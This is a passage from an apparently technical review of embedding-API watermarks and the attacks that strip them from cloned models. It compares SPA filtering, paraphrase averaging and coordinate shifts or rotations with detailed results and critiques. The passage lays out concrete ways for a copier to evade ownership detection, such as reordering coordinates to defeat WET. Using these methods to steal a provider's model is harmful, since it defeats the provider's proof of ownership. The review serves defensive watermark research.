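| AG News | 1.99 (10⁻⁶) | 0.65 (10⁻²) | 0.26 (10⁻¹) | 5.92 (10⁻⁸) | 2.58 (10⁻⁷) | 0.98 (10⁻²) |
| Enron Spam | 5.99 (10⁻⁷) | 0.11 (10⁻¹) | 0.49 (10⁻¹) | 5.19 (10⁻⁸) | 1.56 (10⁻⁴) | 1.25 (10⁻²) |

SPA defeats EmbMarker. Every Δcos is within about half a point of zero, as is normal for a model that was not copied. Random passages work nearly as well, so the copier hardly needs the helper model against a single target.

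The WARDEN results are harder to judge. Fei and colleagues count a p-value of 10⁻² as a success for the attack, but Chen and colleagues count anything below 0.05 as a successful detection. With 20 test texts on each side, 10⁻² could stand for 0.081, 0.034 or 0.012. It could also stand for 0.0040 if Fei and colleagues rounded to the nearest power of ten. A p-value of 0.0040 would establish copying at the usual threshold of 0.005, but not after a correction for WARDEN's multiple tests.

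In one of the four cases, SST2, Δcos is negative, so the p-value is not evidence of copying. The same is true of the attack with random passages on SST2. Fei and colleagues count that attack as a failure because p is 10⁻⁴, but a provider couldn't use that result.

On MIND, by contrast, the Δcos of 2.80% is 30% of the original gap. SPA missed 24 of the 152 watermarked samples, and the clone may have learned the watermark from those. A provider could send more test texts to check whether it did, but would also need a baseline from innocent clones trained on filtered data, which Fei and colleagues don't report.

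Fei and colleagues also combined SPA with CSE, subtracting the suspected watermark only from the embeddings that SPA had flagged. The copier then keeps all its samples and leaves most unaltered. The p-values were again about 10⁻¹ for EmbMarker and 10⁻² for WARDEN. CSE alone had worked better against WARDEN, so the combination mainly helps preserve the embeddings.

### What the attack costs the copier

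SPA needs eleven queries per text instead of one, and ten of them are longer because they include an added passage. If a copier has ten million texts of 100 tokens each and embedding them once costs $100, also embedding each text with ten different 100-token passages raises the total to $2,100. That is 21 times as much, but a company that wants to sell the clone could still afford it.

Choosing the passages took 0.15 seconds per text with the full pool. At that rate, ten million texts would take about 17 days on one machine, though the copier could divide the work among several. A provider that keeps logs may also notice the queries, since the same text would appear eleven times, ten of them with an ending on an unrelated subject.

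The effect of losing data is harder to measure. After SPA, classification accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. With only 500 test texts, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment can't reliably detect a small drop in accuracy. It also tests the provider's remaining embeddings, which SPA doesn't alter, rather than the clone's.

The deletions also skew the training data. If the attack works, nearly every text with a trigger word disappears, and the clone has to handle those words without having seen the provider's embeddings for texts that contain them. In the first version of the paper, Fei and colleagues suggest adding new texts and filtering again. This restores the number of samples, but the filter again removes texts with trigger words.

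### Watermarks without a constant part

SPA works only if the watermark adds a signal that stays the same when the text's meaning changes, and if enough clean samples remain after filtering. Making the watermark rarer doesn't help the provider much. Fei and colleagues found that SPA ranks samples less accurately when few carry a watermark, but with so few, the clone no longer learns the watermark.

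WET transforms every embedding the provider returns, so the copier has no clean samples to keep. Fei and colleagues argue in the first version of their paper that SPA should work against any fixed linear transformation, but they tested it only on EmbMarker and WARDEN.

Adding a passage to a text changes many of the positions that ESpeW overwrites, and the overwritten numbers are only a small part of the vector. Watermarked and unwatermarked embeddings should therefore move by similar amounts under SPA, although Fei and colleagues don't report testing this. They object to ESpeW because the target's values occur unusually often, a weakness that Wang and colleagues had already examined.

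A more thorough solution is to compute the watermark from the meaning of the text. *From Essence to Defense* does this with a neural network that gives each embedding its own signal. In Chen and colleagues' GeoMark, the added vector is constant, but whether the provider adds it depends on the text's meaning, so adding an unrelated passage to the text may switch the watermark off. Chen and colleagues didn't test GeoMark against SPA.

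Fei and colleagues built their own meaning-dependent watermark, in which one network inserts a signal that another can read. SPA found only 14% of the watermarked samples on AG News, 16% on Enron Spam and 21% on SST2. It found 53% on MIND, but a better cut-off would have caught nearly all of them, because the PCA score ranked the samples almost perfectly (AUPRC 0.9999). The watermark therefore wasn't hidden on that dataset.

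The 2024 version presented this watermark as a working defence, with p-values between 10⁻⁷⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Those values seem to have been measured on the embeddings the provider returns, not on a clone's. In the 2025 version, Fei and colleagues report that a clone has difficulty learning a signal that differs from text to text. The p-value was about 10⁻¹ on three datasets and 10⁻² on Enron Spam, no better for the provider than EmbMarker's or WARDEN's after SPA.

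They had a similar result with GuardEmb, a watermark by Liaoyaqi Wang and Minhao Cheng (2024) that also varies its signal with the text. In their reproduction on SST2, the detector missed every watermarked embedding from the clone. This failure on one dataset may be due more to their reproduction than to GuardEmb's design, but both experiments suggest that the constant signal that exposes a watermark to SPA also makes the watermark easy for a clone to learn.

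## Rewriting the queries and averaging the answers: paraphrasing and the WET watermark

SPA changes a query to test whether the answer carries a watermark. A copier can also skip this test and reword every text before sending it, so that many trigger words never reach the provider. In 2024 Shetty and colleagues presented this paraphrasing attack in *WET*, along with a watermark of the same name that doesn't depend on words. The paper's final version appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025.

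### Three ways of rewording

The copier produces P rewordings of each text, sends them all to the API and averages the embeddings:

ē = [e(s_1) + e(s_2) + … + e(s_P)] / P

The attacker then trains the clone on the original text paired with ē. The rewordings mean nearly the same thing, so their average still represents the text well. But if "film" is a trigger word, a rewording that uses "movie" instead gets no watermark. Suppose EmbMarker gives the target a weight of 0.25 for that word and two of five rewordings keep it. The target's weight in the average is about 0.10.

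Shetty and colleagues tried three paraphrasing methods, using each to generate up to five rewordings per text. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, a short instruction to rewrite the text. They also used DIPPER, a model trained specifically to paraphrase. For the third method, they used NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, to translate each text into Chinese, Japanese, French, German or Hindi and then back into English.

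Some rewordings were poor. In Shetty's examples, translating text into Chinese and back changed the company name "tenaska" to "Fish" and an extra 1.3 million barrels of oil a day to 13 million. For some offensive spam, GPT-3.5 returned an apology instead of a rewording. Shetty and colleagues therefore dropped rewordings whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.80 with the original text's embedding, and used the original if none were left. After they also removed duplicates, the average number of GPT-3.5 rewordings per text was 2.7 for Enron Spam, 3.3 for SST2, 3.4 for MIND and 4.9 for AG News.

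Rewording the texts costs more than embedding them. At OpenAI's June 2024 prices, Shetty put the cost of five GPT-3.5 rewordings of all four datasets at just under $105, compared with about $5 for embedding them. Rewording ten million 100-token texts once each would cost about $2,000 at those prices, similar to the cost of SPA. DIPPER and NLLB are free to download, so the copier pays only for computing time.

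### Results against EmbMarker and WARDEN

The table gives the AUC in per cent, with Δcos in brackets. WARDEN used four targets. The innocent models are clones of an unwatermarked service, trained in the same way on embeddings averaged over rewordings.

| Dataset | Rewording | EmbMarker | WARDEN | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron Spam | none | 93.5 (5.44) | 97.4 (5.20) | – |
| | GPT-3.5 | 49.8 (−0.03) | 68.9 (0.70) | 57.3 (0.32) |
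| | DIPPER | 61.9 (0.63) | 67.5 (0.46) | 42.3 (−0.18) |
| | NLLB | 65.3 (0.69) | 72.0 (0.65) | 58.0 (0.27) |
| SST2 | none | 95.0 (4.05) | 86.8 (2.57) | – |
| | GPT-3.5 | 68.2 (0.68) | 75.9 (0.93) | 70.8 (0.65) |
| | DIPPER | 80.0 (0.94) | 72.0 (0.90) | 67.5 (0.54) |
| | NLLB | 78.2 (0.76) | 69.4 (1.06) | 59.5 (0.22) |
| MIND | none | 93.1 (3.93) | 98.1 (5.27) | – |
| | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 (1.04) | 79.4 (1.85) | 70.8 (1.09) |
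| | DIPPER | 90.2 (2.22) | 96.7 (3.47) | 76.3 (1.23) |
| | NLLB | 85.8 (2.11) | 97.8 (3.89) | 75.0 (1.17) |
| AG News | none | 100 (12.53) | 100 (14.46) | – |
| | GPT-3.5 | 99.2 (4.66) | 100 (7.23) | 88.5 (1.87) |
| | DIPPER | 100 (6.68) | 100 (11.04) | 84.5 (1.28) |
| | NLLB | 100 (6.30) | 100 (10.56) | 85.3 (1.35) |

Innocent models score AUCs between 84.5% and 88.5% on AG News, so 50%, the level of guessing, is the wrong baseline here. With 20 test texts on each side, an innocent model's AUC would vary by chance around 50% with a standard deviation of about 9 points. That could explain the 57.3% on Enron Spam but not the values on AG News. On AG News, innocent models had a positive Δcos even without rewording, probably because of the choice of trigger words. Shetty and colleagues give no AUC for innocent models without rewording, so it is unclear whether the attack itself raises the baseline.

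The high baseline could lead to false accusations. With 20 texts on each side, the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same count of pairs as the AUC, gives a p-value below 0.005 once the AUC reaches about 76%. Four of the twelve innocent clones reach that level, including all three on AG News. In his thesis, Shetty reports only the accuracy of these innocent models, not their detection scores.

Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed EmbMarker's signal on Enron Spam, SST2 and MIND, where the clone's AUC was below the innocent model's and its Δcos was about the same or lower. With WARDEN, the clone's AUC stayed 5 to 12 points above the innocent model's. Part of that difference may arise because WARDEN keeps the best of several tests, and on Enron Spam the AUC varied by almost 8 points from run to run. A provider could hardly prove copying from such a difference with so few test texts, but might with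 more.

DIPPER and NLLB failed against WARDEN on MIND, where the AUC stayed at about 97%, although Shetty and colleagues call AG News the only exception to the attack's success. These methods may change too little in a news headline. In one example, DIPPER only changed "low-income families" to "families with low incomes".

Rewording lowered classification accuracy by about one point on average. The largest loss was 3.2 points, for DIPPER with WARDEN on Enron Spam. Rewording is also fairly harmless when there is no watermark to remove. On SST2, models without a watermark had accuracies of 91.2% to 92.4% after rewording, compared with 87.0% after CSE. A copier who can't tell whether a watermark exists therefore risks losing less accuracy by rewording than by using CSE.

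### Why averaging weakens the watermark

The attack also gives the copier several embeddings per text, so the extra data might have affected the result. To test this, Shetty and colleagues added the rewordings to the training data as separate samples instead of averaging them. WARDEN then became easier to detect. On MIND, Δcos rose from 5.54% to between 12.74% and 15.58%, and the AUC was above 96% for every dataset and method.

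The difference probably comes from how texts are paired with embeddings in the clone's training data. When rewordings are separate samples, each is presumably paired with its own embedding, so a text containing a trigger word still has a watermarked embedding. In the attack, the original text is paired with the average embedding of its rewordings, which may not contain the trigger word.

A simple formula describes this. Suppose a rewording of a text with a trigger word contains one with probability r, a rewording of a text without one contains one with probability b, and the watermark always has weight w. The expected weight in the average is rw in the first case and bw in the second. The clone can link the original's trigger words to the target only through the difference:

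signal = w(r − b)

If the rewordings were perfect copies of the original, r would be 1, b would be 0, and the signal would be at full strength. The number of rewordings doesn't appear in the formula because averaging more of them reduces random variation without changing the expected weight. This agrees with Shetty's finding that one rewording per text works about as well as five.

Shetty and colleagues offer a different argument. It starts from the simplified model in which 22.2% of 50-word texts contain a trigger word. They also assume that any text with a trigger gets the same weight and that the rewordings are independent of one another. The number X of watermarked rewordings among five then follows a binomial distribution:

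P(X = j) = C(5, j) × 0.222^j × 0.778^(5−j)

The average weight is X/5 of the full weight. The next table gives the resulting probabilities for texts of 50 words and of ten.

| Weight, as a share of the full weight | One text, 50 words | Average of five, 50 words | One text, 10 words | Average of five, 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 28.6% | 95.1% | 77.8% |
| 0.2 | – | 40.7% | – | 20.0% |
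| 0.4 | – | 23.2% | – | 2.1% |
| 0.6 or more | 22.2% | 7.6% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

For 50 words, averaging cuts the chance of a weight above 0.4 from 22% to about 8%. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the clone neglects the diluted watermark. But averaging leaves the mean weight at 0.222 and raises the chance that a sample carries at least some watermark from 22% to 71%. Their conclusion holds only if the clone ignores weak watermarks, and its training gives no reason to expect that. A clone that minimises squared error learns the average of the embeddings it sees for similar texts, and faint shifts count towards that average.

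The model also doesn't account for how the trigger words in a text's rewordings depend on those in the original. If they were independent, r would equal b and the clone couldn't learn the watermark from texts of any length, which the results on AG News contradict.

The published text lengths also need correcting. Shetty and colleagues cite their dataset table for the figure of 50 words, but the lengths in that table must be in characters. It lists averages, without a unit, of 35 for Enron Spam, 54 for SST2, 66 for MIND and 236 for AG News. Enron Spam has 377,000 tokens in total according to the same paper, or about 11 per text, and the other totals work out at about 15 tokens per text for SST2 and MIND and 55 for AG News. An English token is about four characters long, which fits the listed lengths. In words, the averages are roughly 6 for Enron Spam, 9 for SST2, 11 for MIND and 40 for AG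 News.

The 50-word example is therefore closest in length to the texts in AG News, the dataset where the attack failed. For a ten-word text, which is more typical of the other three datasets, averaging cuts the chance of a weight above 0.4 from 4.9% to 0.1%, a much larger reduction than in the published example. The correction makes the argument look better for short texts but doesn't fix the problems with its assumptions.

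Shetty and colleagues suspect that the attack fails on AG News because rewording long texts can introduce new trigger words. But in the formula above, new trigger words in unmarked texts would raise b and weaken the signal, so they can't explain why the watermark survives. It more likely survives because long texts often contain several trigger words and a rewording keeps at least one. Before the attack, the signal on AG News was also more than twice as strong as on the other datasets, so more of it was left afterward.

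Shetty and colleagues point out that a copier can avoid the problem by using short texts. But a clone trained only on headlines may represent longer documents badly, and many customers buy embeddings to search long documents.

### What later papers found

Yang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 with DIPPER, NLLB and GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model, and also tried it on ESpeW. Chen and colleagues published another repetition with GPT-4o-mini in 2026. The table gives the p-values for GPT-4o-mini, with Δcos as a percentage in brackets where the paper reports it.

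| Dataset | WARDEN, Yang and colleagues | WARDEN, Chen and colleagues | ESpeW, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | > 0.25 (0.01) | > 0.15 | > 0.83 (0.31) |
| MIND | > 0.07 (1.01) | < 10⁻⁵ | > 0.39 (0.79) |
| AG News | < 10⁻¹⁰ (7.97) | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻³ (1.73) |
| Enron Spam | < 0.02 (0.88) | < 10⁻⁴ | > 0.28 (0.17) |

Neither group could detect WARDEN's watermark on SST2, but both detected it on AG News. Their results differ on MIND and Enron Spam. Chen and colleagues detected the watermark clearly on both, yet they list WARDEN as defeated by paraphrasing, presumably because it failed on one dataset. Yang and colleagues count the Enron Spam clone as detected, but a bound of 0.02 is weak evidence when the test takes the better of two targets.

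ESpeW did worse than WARDEN. Rewording with GPT-4o-mini removed its signal on three datasets, although the signal was still detectable on MIND after rewording with DIPPER or NLLB, with p-values below 0.01. Like WARDEN, ESpeW needs a trigger word. It also overwrites different positions in each text's embedding, so averaging the embeddings of several watermarked rewordings probably dilutes each overwritten number. The variation that protects ESpeW against CSE may therefore help the copier here. Yang and colleagues state that both watermarks fail against DIPPER, but by their own 5% threshold they detected WARDEN on AG News and Enron Spam, and ESpeW on AG News and MIND.

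### WET: a secret matrix for every embedding

WET has no trigger words to remove, because the provider alters every embedding in the same way. It multiplies the original embedding by a secret matrix T and restores the length to 1:

e_p = T e_o / ‖T e_o‖

The first row of T has 25 random positive numbers at random positions and zeros elsewhere, and the numbers add up to 1. Each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front, which makes T a circulant matrix. Before rescaling, each number in the embedding the customer receives is therefore a weighted average of 25 numbers from the original embedding.

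In three dimensions, with two non-zero numbers per row, T could be

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose a text's original embedding e_o is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then T e_o = (0.16, 0.76, 0.48), and the customer receives (0.18, 0.83, 0.53) after rescaling. The cosine between this vector and the original is only 0.53.

To test a suspect service, the provider sends it an ordinary text and applies the inverse of T to the embedding it returns, or the pseudoinverse, the closest equivalent, if T isn't square. The provider then compares the result with its original embedding of the same text. In the example, a perfect clone returns (0.18, 0.83, 0.53), which the inverse turns into (0.66, 0, 0.88). This points in the same direction as the original, (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the cosine is 1. A clone of the service without a watermark returns (0.6, 0, 0.8), which the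 inverse turns into (0.8, 0.8, −0.2), and the cosine is 0.28.

The test queries look like any customer's, so the suspect can't single them out. But the test assumes that the suspect returns the coordinates unchanged and in order, so rearranging them defeats it.

The circulant form makes the inversion reliable. A clone never reproduces the provider's embeddings exactly, and inverting a badly chosen matrix magnifies the clone's errors. The condition number measures how large this magnification can be. Shetty found an average condition number of 152 for circulant matrices with 25 numbers per row and about 51,600 for matrices with independently random rows. On Enron Spam, using a random matrix instead of a circulant one cut Δcos from 89% to 23%, though the AUC was still 99.96%.

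The number of non-zero entries per row, k, is a compromise. With k = 1, T only shifts the coordinates, which preserves every angle between embeddings but leaves just 1,536 possible keys. Mixing all 1,536 coordinates into each output lowered accuracy on MIND from 77.2% to 74.3%. Accuracy began to fall noticeably when k exceeded 100.

### Why averaging leaves WET in place

Shetty and colleagues prove that the paraphrasing attack can't average the matrix away. Let e_1 to e_P be the original embeddings of the rewordings, and let α_i = 1 / ‖T e_i‖ be the factor that restores the length of each watermarked one. The copier's average is then

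(1/P) × (α_1 T e_1 + … + α_P T e_P) = T × [(α_1 e_1 + … + α_P e_P) / P]

Multiplying vectors by T before or after adding them gives the same result, so T moves outside the sum. The right-hand side is T applied to a weighted average of the original embeddings. Averaging therefore doesn't remove T, and applying T's inverse recovers the weighted average. That average has nearly the same direction as the original text's embedding as long as the rewordings keep the meaning.

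(The paper writes the result as a full WET transformation of the average, including the rescaling to length 1. Strictly, the two sides can differ in length, but this doesn't affect the cosine.)

The proof covers only the training data, so whether a clone learns the transformation has to be tested. In these experiments it did. Shetty and colleagues report an AUC of 100% on all four datasets, with or without any of the three rewording methods. Δcos was between 86% and 89% without the attack and between 83% and 88% with it. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with their own rewordings, where Δcos was at least 86% in every case. In their tests WET also survived CSE, although Δcos fell to between 18% and 29%.

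WET's AUC of 100% isn't directly comparable with WARDEN's 68.9%, because WET has no trigger texts to compare with ordinary ones. Shetty and colleagues instead compared the clone with a second clone, trained on embeddings watermarked with a different matrix. The AUC was also 100% when they used embeddings without a watermark for the comparison. As with the other watermarks, neither comparison involved an independently developed rival model.

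Shetty and colleagues also report an AUC of 100% with a single test text in each set. That AUC compares only one pair of cosines, so it would be 100% half the time by chance. The size of the gap, at least 90 percentage points on every dataset, is the evidence for their claim that one text can be enough.

### Objections to WET

*From Essence to Defense* criticises WET for noticeably distorting the embeddings. Chen and colleagues report similarities to the original embeddings of between −1.5% and 1% for WET, compared with about 98% for WARDEN. But a low similarity does little harm by itself, because customers compare the returned embeddings with one another, and the provider has transformed them all in the same way. In Shetty and colleagues' experiments, classification accuracy with WET was within 0.4 points of WARDEN's on all four datasets. However, a matrix that isn't a pure shift or rotation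 changes some of the angles between embeddings, and Shetty and colleagues didn't test whether this affects search results.

The change matters more to existing customers, because embeddings they stored before the provider introduced WET would no longer match new ones. They would have to embed their whole collection again.

Shetty and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness. Every row of a circulant matrix is a shifted copy of the first, so an attacker who recovers one row has the whole matrix. The attacker can then invert it, as the provider does in the ownership test, and train the clone on clean embeddings. They estimate that the effort of finding the transformation grows as n^k, where n is the number of dimensions. For 1,536 dimensions and k = 25, that makes guessing impractical, but the estimate doesn't cover an attacker with other information. Customers who kept embeddings from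 before the watermark could compare them with watermarked embeddings of the same texts, which could reveal the matrix, so a provider would be safer introducing WET together with a new model.

Drawing new random weights for each row would remove the weakness, but it raised the average condition number to about 14,300 and cut Δcos on Enron Spam to 22%. A provider could perhaps avoid the inversion by comparing the suspect's embedding directly with T e_o, which it can compute for any text. That would allow a less regular matrix, but Shetty and colleagues didn't test this.

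## Applying a linear transformation to the clone's output

Rearranging the coordinates of the clone's output defeats WET's ownership test. More generally, a copier can apply a fixed formula to every output before sending it to the customer. This requires no extra queries or retraining, and some formulas leave the output just as useful to the customer.

### Shifts, permutations and rotations

The simplest formula moves every coordinate one place along and brings the last one to the front:

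S(v) = (v_d, v_1, v_2, …, v_{d−1})

The dot product of two shifted vectors is a_d b_d + a_1 b_1 + … + a_{d−1} b_{d−1}. These are the same products as before in a different order, so the sum is the same. Setting b = a shows that lengths don't change either, and so neither does any cosine. The argument works for every reordering of the coordinates. It extends to any matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, which includes all rotations and reflections:

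(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

Customers compare the clone's embeddings only with one another, so their searches return the same results with the same scores.

The provider's stored target embedding e_t has not gone through the transformation, however, so the test now computes cos(Re, e_t), which equals cos(e, Rᵀe_t). This measures how close e is to Rᵀe_t, a direction unrelated to the watermark.

Suppose the target is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the clone has learned it perfectly. The table shows the clone's embeddings of three texts before and after a shift by one place.

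| Text | Embedding | Cosine to stored target | Shifted embedding | Cosine to stored target | Cosine to shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target text | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Trigger text | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The gap between the trigger text and the ordinary text was 0.48. After the shift it is −0.36, because the ordinary text happens to land exactly on the stored target. The cosine between the two texts is still 0.64.

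### Asking the suspect service for the target

Peng and colleagues proposed a defense against this attack in the paper that introduced EmbMarker. The provider replaces the stored target vector with the suspect service's own embedding of the secret target text. This re-queried target also helps against CSE. In the example, it brings the gap back to 0.48 (last column of the table).

The next table compares their results for the stored target without an attack and the re-queried target under a shift.

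| Dataset | Δcos, stored target, no shift | Δcos, re-queried target, shift | p-value under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 4.07% | 2.50% | < 10⁻⁵ |
| MIND | 4.64% | 4.12% | < 10⁻⁵ |
| AG News | 12.85% | 8.59% | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Enron Spam | 6.17% | 4.96% | < 10⁻⁶ |

The provider still detects all four clones easily, but the gaps are 11% to 39% smaller. The test probably loses some signal because it relies on the clone's embedding of the target text, which is only approximate. The shift can't be responsible, since it doesn't change the cosines between the clone's own outputs.

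Peng and colleagues also prove that applying any similarity-preserving transformation to the same clone's output gives the same test result. Every cosine between a test text and the re-queried target is the same under all such transformations, so Δcos, Δl2 and the p-value are too. Leaving the output unchanged is one of these transformations, so a shift, a permutation or a rotation does not help the copier against this version of the test.

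The proof assumes that the service treats every query alike, including the target text. It doesn't show that the clone has a detectable watermark in the first place, and it doesn't cover formulas that change cosines.

*Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* claims to prove that existing watermarks are vulnerable to all three operations in its title. For EmbMarker, it analyses only the test with a stored target, although the version that re-queries the target had been public since 2023. Its example is a 180° rotation, which negates every vector and reverses the sign of Δcos. But the p-value of the usual KS test wouldn't change, and the provider would recognise the negation from the average cosine of −0.83 for ordinary texts. Scaling wouldn't defeat the test either, since multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change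 its cosine with any other vector.

### Stretching an axis

A general invertible matrix A does change cosines. With M = AᵀA, the new cosine between two texts is

cos(Aa, Ab) = aᵀMb / √(aᵀMa × bᵀMb)

For a rotation, M is the identity matrix and the formula gives the original cosine. Any other invertible matrix stretches space by different factors along perpendicular axes and then rotates it. The rotation doesn't change the cosines, so only the stretching matters.

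Multiplying the second coordinate of the example's unshifted vectors by 3 raises the trigger text's cosine to the re-queried target from 0.96 to 0.99 and the ordinary text's from 0.48 to 0.89, so the gap shrinks from 0.48 to 0.10. Stretching the third coordinate instead widens the gap to 0.79. The proof no longer applies because the stretched service and the original give different cosines. A copier who doesn't know the target can't tell which axis to stretch to hide the watermark and which would make it easier to detect.

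The stretch can also change search rankings. Suppose a customer searches with the ordinary text as the query, and the collection holds the target text and a document with the embedding (1, 0, 0). The document originally ranks first, with a cosine of 0.60 to the query against 0.48 for the target text. Tripling the second coordinate moves the target text into first place, with a cosine of 0.89 against 0.24 for the document.

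A classification test might miss this damage entirely. A linear classifier scores an embedding e by its dot product with a weight vector w. Since w · e equals (A⁻¹)ᵀw · Ae, a classifier trained on the stretched embeddings Ae can reach the same scores with different weights. Classification accuracy therefore understates the damage that strong stretches do for customers who buy embeddings for search.

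CSE's elimination step is an extreme version of the same idea, because it shrinks 50 directions to zero. It can't be inverted, and it acts on the training data instead of the finished service.

Translation, which adds the same vector to every output, has a similar effect on search scores. It preserves distances but not cosines. If a copier adds a vector of length 5 to embeddings of length 1, every cosine between them ends up at 0.92 or higher, so a customer who counts 0.9 as a close match would match everything. In the fingerprinting paper, a random mix of rotation, scaling and translation again lowered classifier accuracy only slightly, by between 0.9 and 2.8 points on the four text datasets.

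Yang and colleagues published one of the few tests of linear transformations that change the cosine similarity between embeddings. They cloned a model on SST2 that carried their own watermark, RegionMarker, which responds to a text's meaning instead of trigger words.

| Change to the embeddings | Δcos | p-value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.90% | < 10⁻⁴ | 93.2% |
| Random permutation | 3.35% | < 10⁻³ | 93.5% |
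| tanh of every coordinate | 3.75% | < 10⁻³ | 93.6% |
| Random non-orthogonal matrix | 3.22% | < 10⁻³ | 93.2% |

The watermark survived all three transformations, but Δcos fell by about the same amount each time. The permutation doesn't change the clone's cosines, so most of the fall probably comes from switching to re-queried targets.

The other two maps also distort the embeddings less than one might expect. The function tanh pushes large positive numbers towards 1 but hardly changes small ones. A typical coordinate of a length-1 vector with 1,536 dimensions is about 0.026, which tanh changes by about 0.02%. Random matrices of this size nearly preserve angles. If the entries are independent and normally distributed and the output keeps 1,536 numbers, a cosine of 0.83 typically changes by less than 0.01. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a stretch strong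 enough to reorder search results.

### Why a shift defeats WET

Yang and colleagues call their main version of this attack "dimension perturbation". It either shifts the embedding by 100 places or keeps only the first 1,024 of its 1,536 numbers. The table gives Δcos in per cent, with the bound on the p-value in brackets.

| Dataset | WARDEN, shift | WARDEN, cut | ESpeW, shift | ESpeW, cut | WET, no attack | WET, shift |
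|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2.32 (< 10⁻³) | 3.14 (< 10⁻⁵) | 1.34 (< 0.003) | 1.76 (< 10⁻³) | 89.57 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | −0.62 (> 0.46) |
| MIND | 3.84 (< 10⁻⁵) | 3.77 (< 10⁻⁵) | 2.37 (< 10⁻³) | 2.57 (< 10⁻³) | 84.78 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | −2.53 (> 0.27) |
| AG News | 7.94 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 7.46 (< 10⁻⁵) | 7.16 (< 10⁻³) | 6.04 (< 10⁻³) | 89.81 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | −0.23 (> 0.63) |
| Enron Spam | 4.39 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | 3.69 (< 10⁻⁵) | 3.84 (< 10⁻³) | 3.17 (< 10⁻³) | 87.10 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | −1.23 (> 0.08) |

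The WARDEN and ESpeW watermarks survive a linear transformation because the provider can query the suspect model again for their target embeddings. WET has no target embedding; it multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix T. The transformation removed WET's signal on all four datasets and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues give no figures for shortening the output to 1,024 numbers, because applying the inverse of T requires 1,536, but they count that case as a failure for WET.

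Each row of the inverse of T contains weights for combining particular coordinates. If the coordinates have moved, the weights are applied to the wrong ones. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a perfect clone returned (0.18, 0.83, 0.53), and the inverse turned it into (0.66, 0, 0.88), which points the same way as the original embedding. If the copier shifts the output to (0.53, 0.18, 0.83), the inverse gives (0.88, 0.66, 0), and the cosine to the original drops from 1 to 0.48.

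But (0.88, 0.66, 0) holds the same three numbers as before, one place along. This is no coincidence. Shetty and colleagues build T so that each row is a shifted copy of the row above. For such a matrix, shifting a vector and then multiplying it by T gives the same result as multiplying first and shifting afterwards, so TS = ST and

T⁻¹S(Te_o) = T⁻¹T(Se_o) = Se_o

The provider thus recovers its original embedding, shifted by the number of places the copier chose. It could try all 1,536 shifts and keep the best match. Innocent models would have to go through the same search, because the highest of 1,536 cosines will be larger than a single one even for them. WET's usual gap of more than 80 points is easily wide enough to allow for this increase. Yang and colleagues don't try this search.

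The provider may also be able to repair the cut by deleting the last 512 rows of T and using the pseudoinverse of what remains. Shetty and colleagues already allow for a pseudoinverse when T isn't square. If the original embedding's squared length were spread evenly over all directions, the recovered vector would keep two thirds of it and have a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with the original.

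Neither repair helps against a random permutation, because it doesn't commute with T and there are far too many permutations to try. WET as published therefore fails against a copier who reorders the coordinates, though the shift in this experiment is a weak example of the problem.

### VLPMarker: a near-rotation as the watermark

A watermark can itself be a transformation that nearly preserves cosines. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service* for CLIP, a type of model that places images and their captions in the same embedding space. Their watermark, VLPMarker, multiplies every image and caption embedding by a secret matrix W.

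To train W, the provider collects 1,024 pairs of images and captions and shuffles them so that the captions no longer fit. Training then pulls each mismatched image and caption together. After each step, a second rule pushes W back towards a rotation:

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

Along an axis that W stretches by a factor s, this update replaces s with (1 + β)s − βs³. A factor of 1.10 becomes 1.098, a factor of 0.90 becomes 0.902, and a factor of 1 does not change. Because W is close to a rotation, it hardly changes how well images match captions, so customers notice little. On six image datasets, performance fell by at most 0.2 points.

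VLPMarker has two ownership tests. The first applies the inverse of W to the suspect's embeddings and compares the result with the provider's originals, much as WET does a year later. The second checks whether the mismatched pairs are closer together in the suspect service than in the provider's original model. Tang and colleagues tried both on a clone trained on three million image–caption pairs. Without a shift, the embeddings recovered in the first test had an average cosine similarity of 99.81% to the originals. With a shift, the first test stops working for the same reason as WET's. The second test compares two outputs of the suspect service with each other, so the shift did not change its result, a Δcos of 11.60% and a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

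That result is hard to trust, though. An exact rotation doesn't change the distance between an image and a caption, so the pair test depends entirely on how far W departs from a rotation. Tang and colleagues give a Δl2 of −0.72% for the same clone, which by the relation Δl2 = −2Δcos would mean a Δcos of only 0.36%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Their comparison also includes only one unwatermarked model, the provider's own, which scores zero by definition. An independently trained CLIP model might well place the mismatched pairs at different distances even without a watermark.

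### Estimating the formula from matched pairs

A provider that doesn't know which transformation the copier used can send the same texts to the suspect service and to its own model, then look for the transformation that best maps one set of embeddings onto the other.

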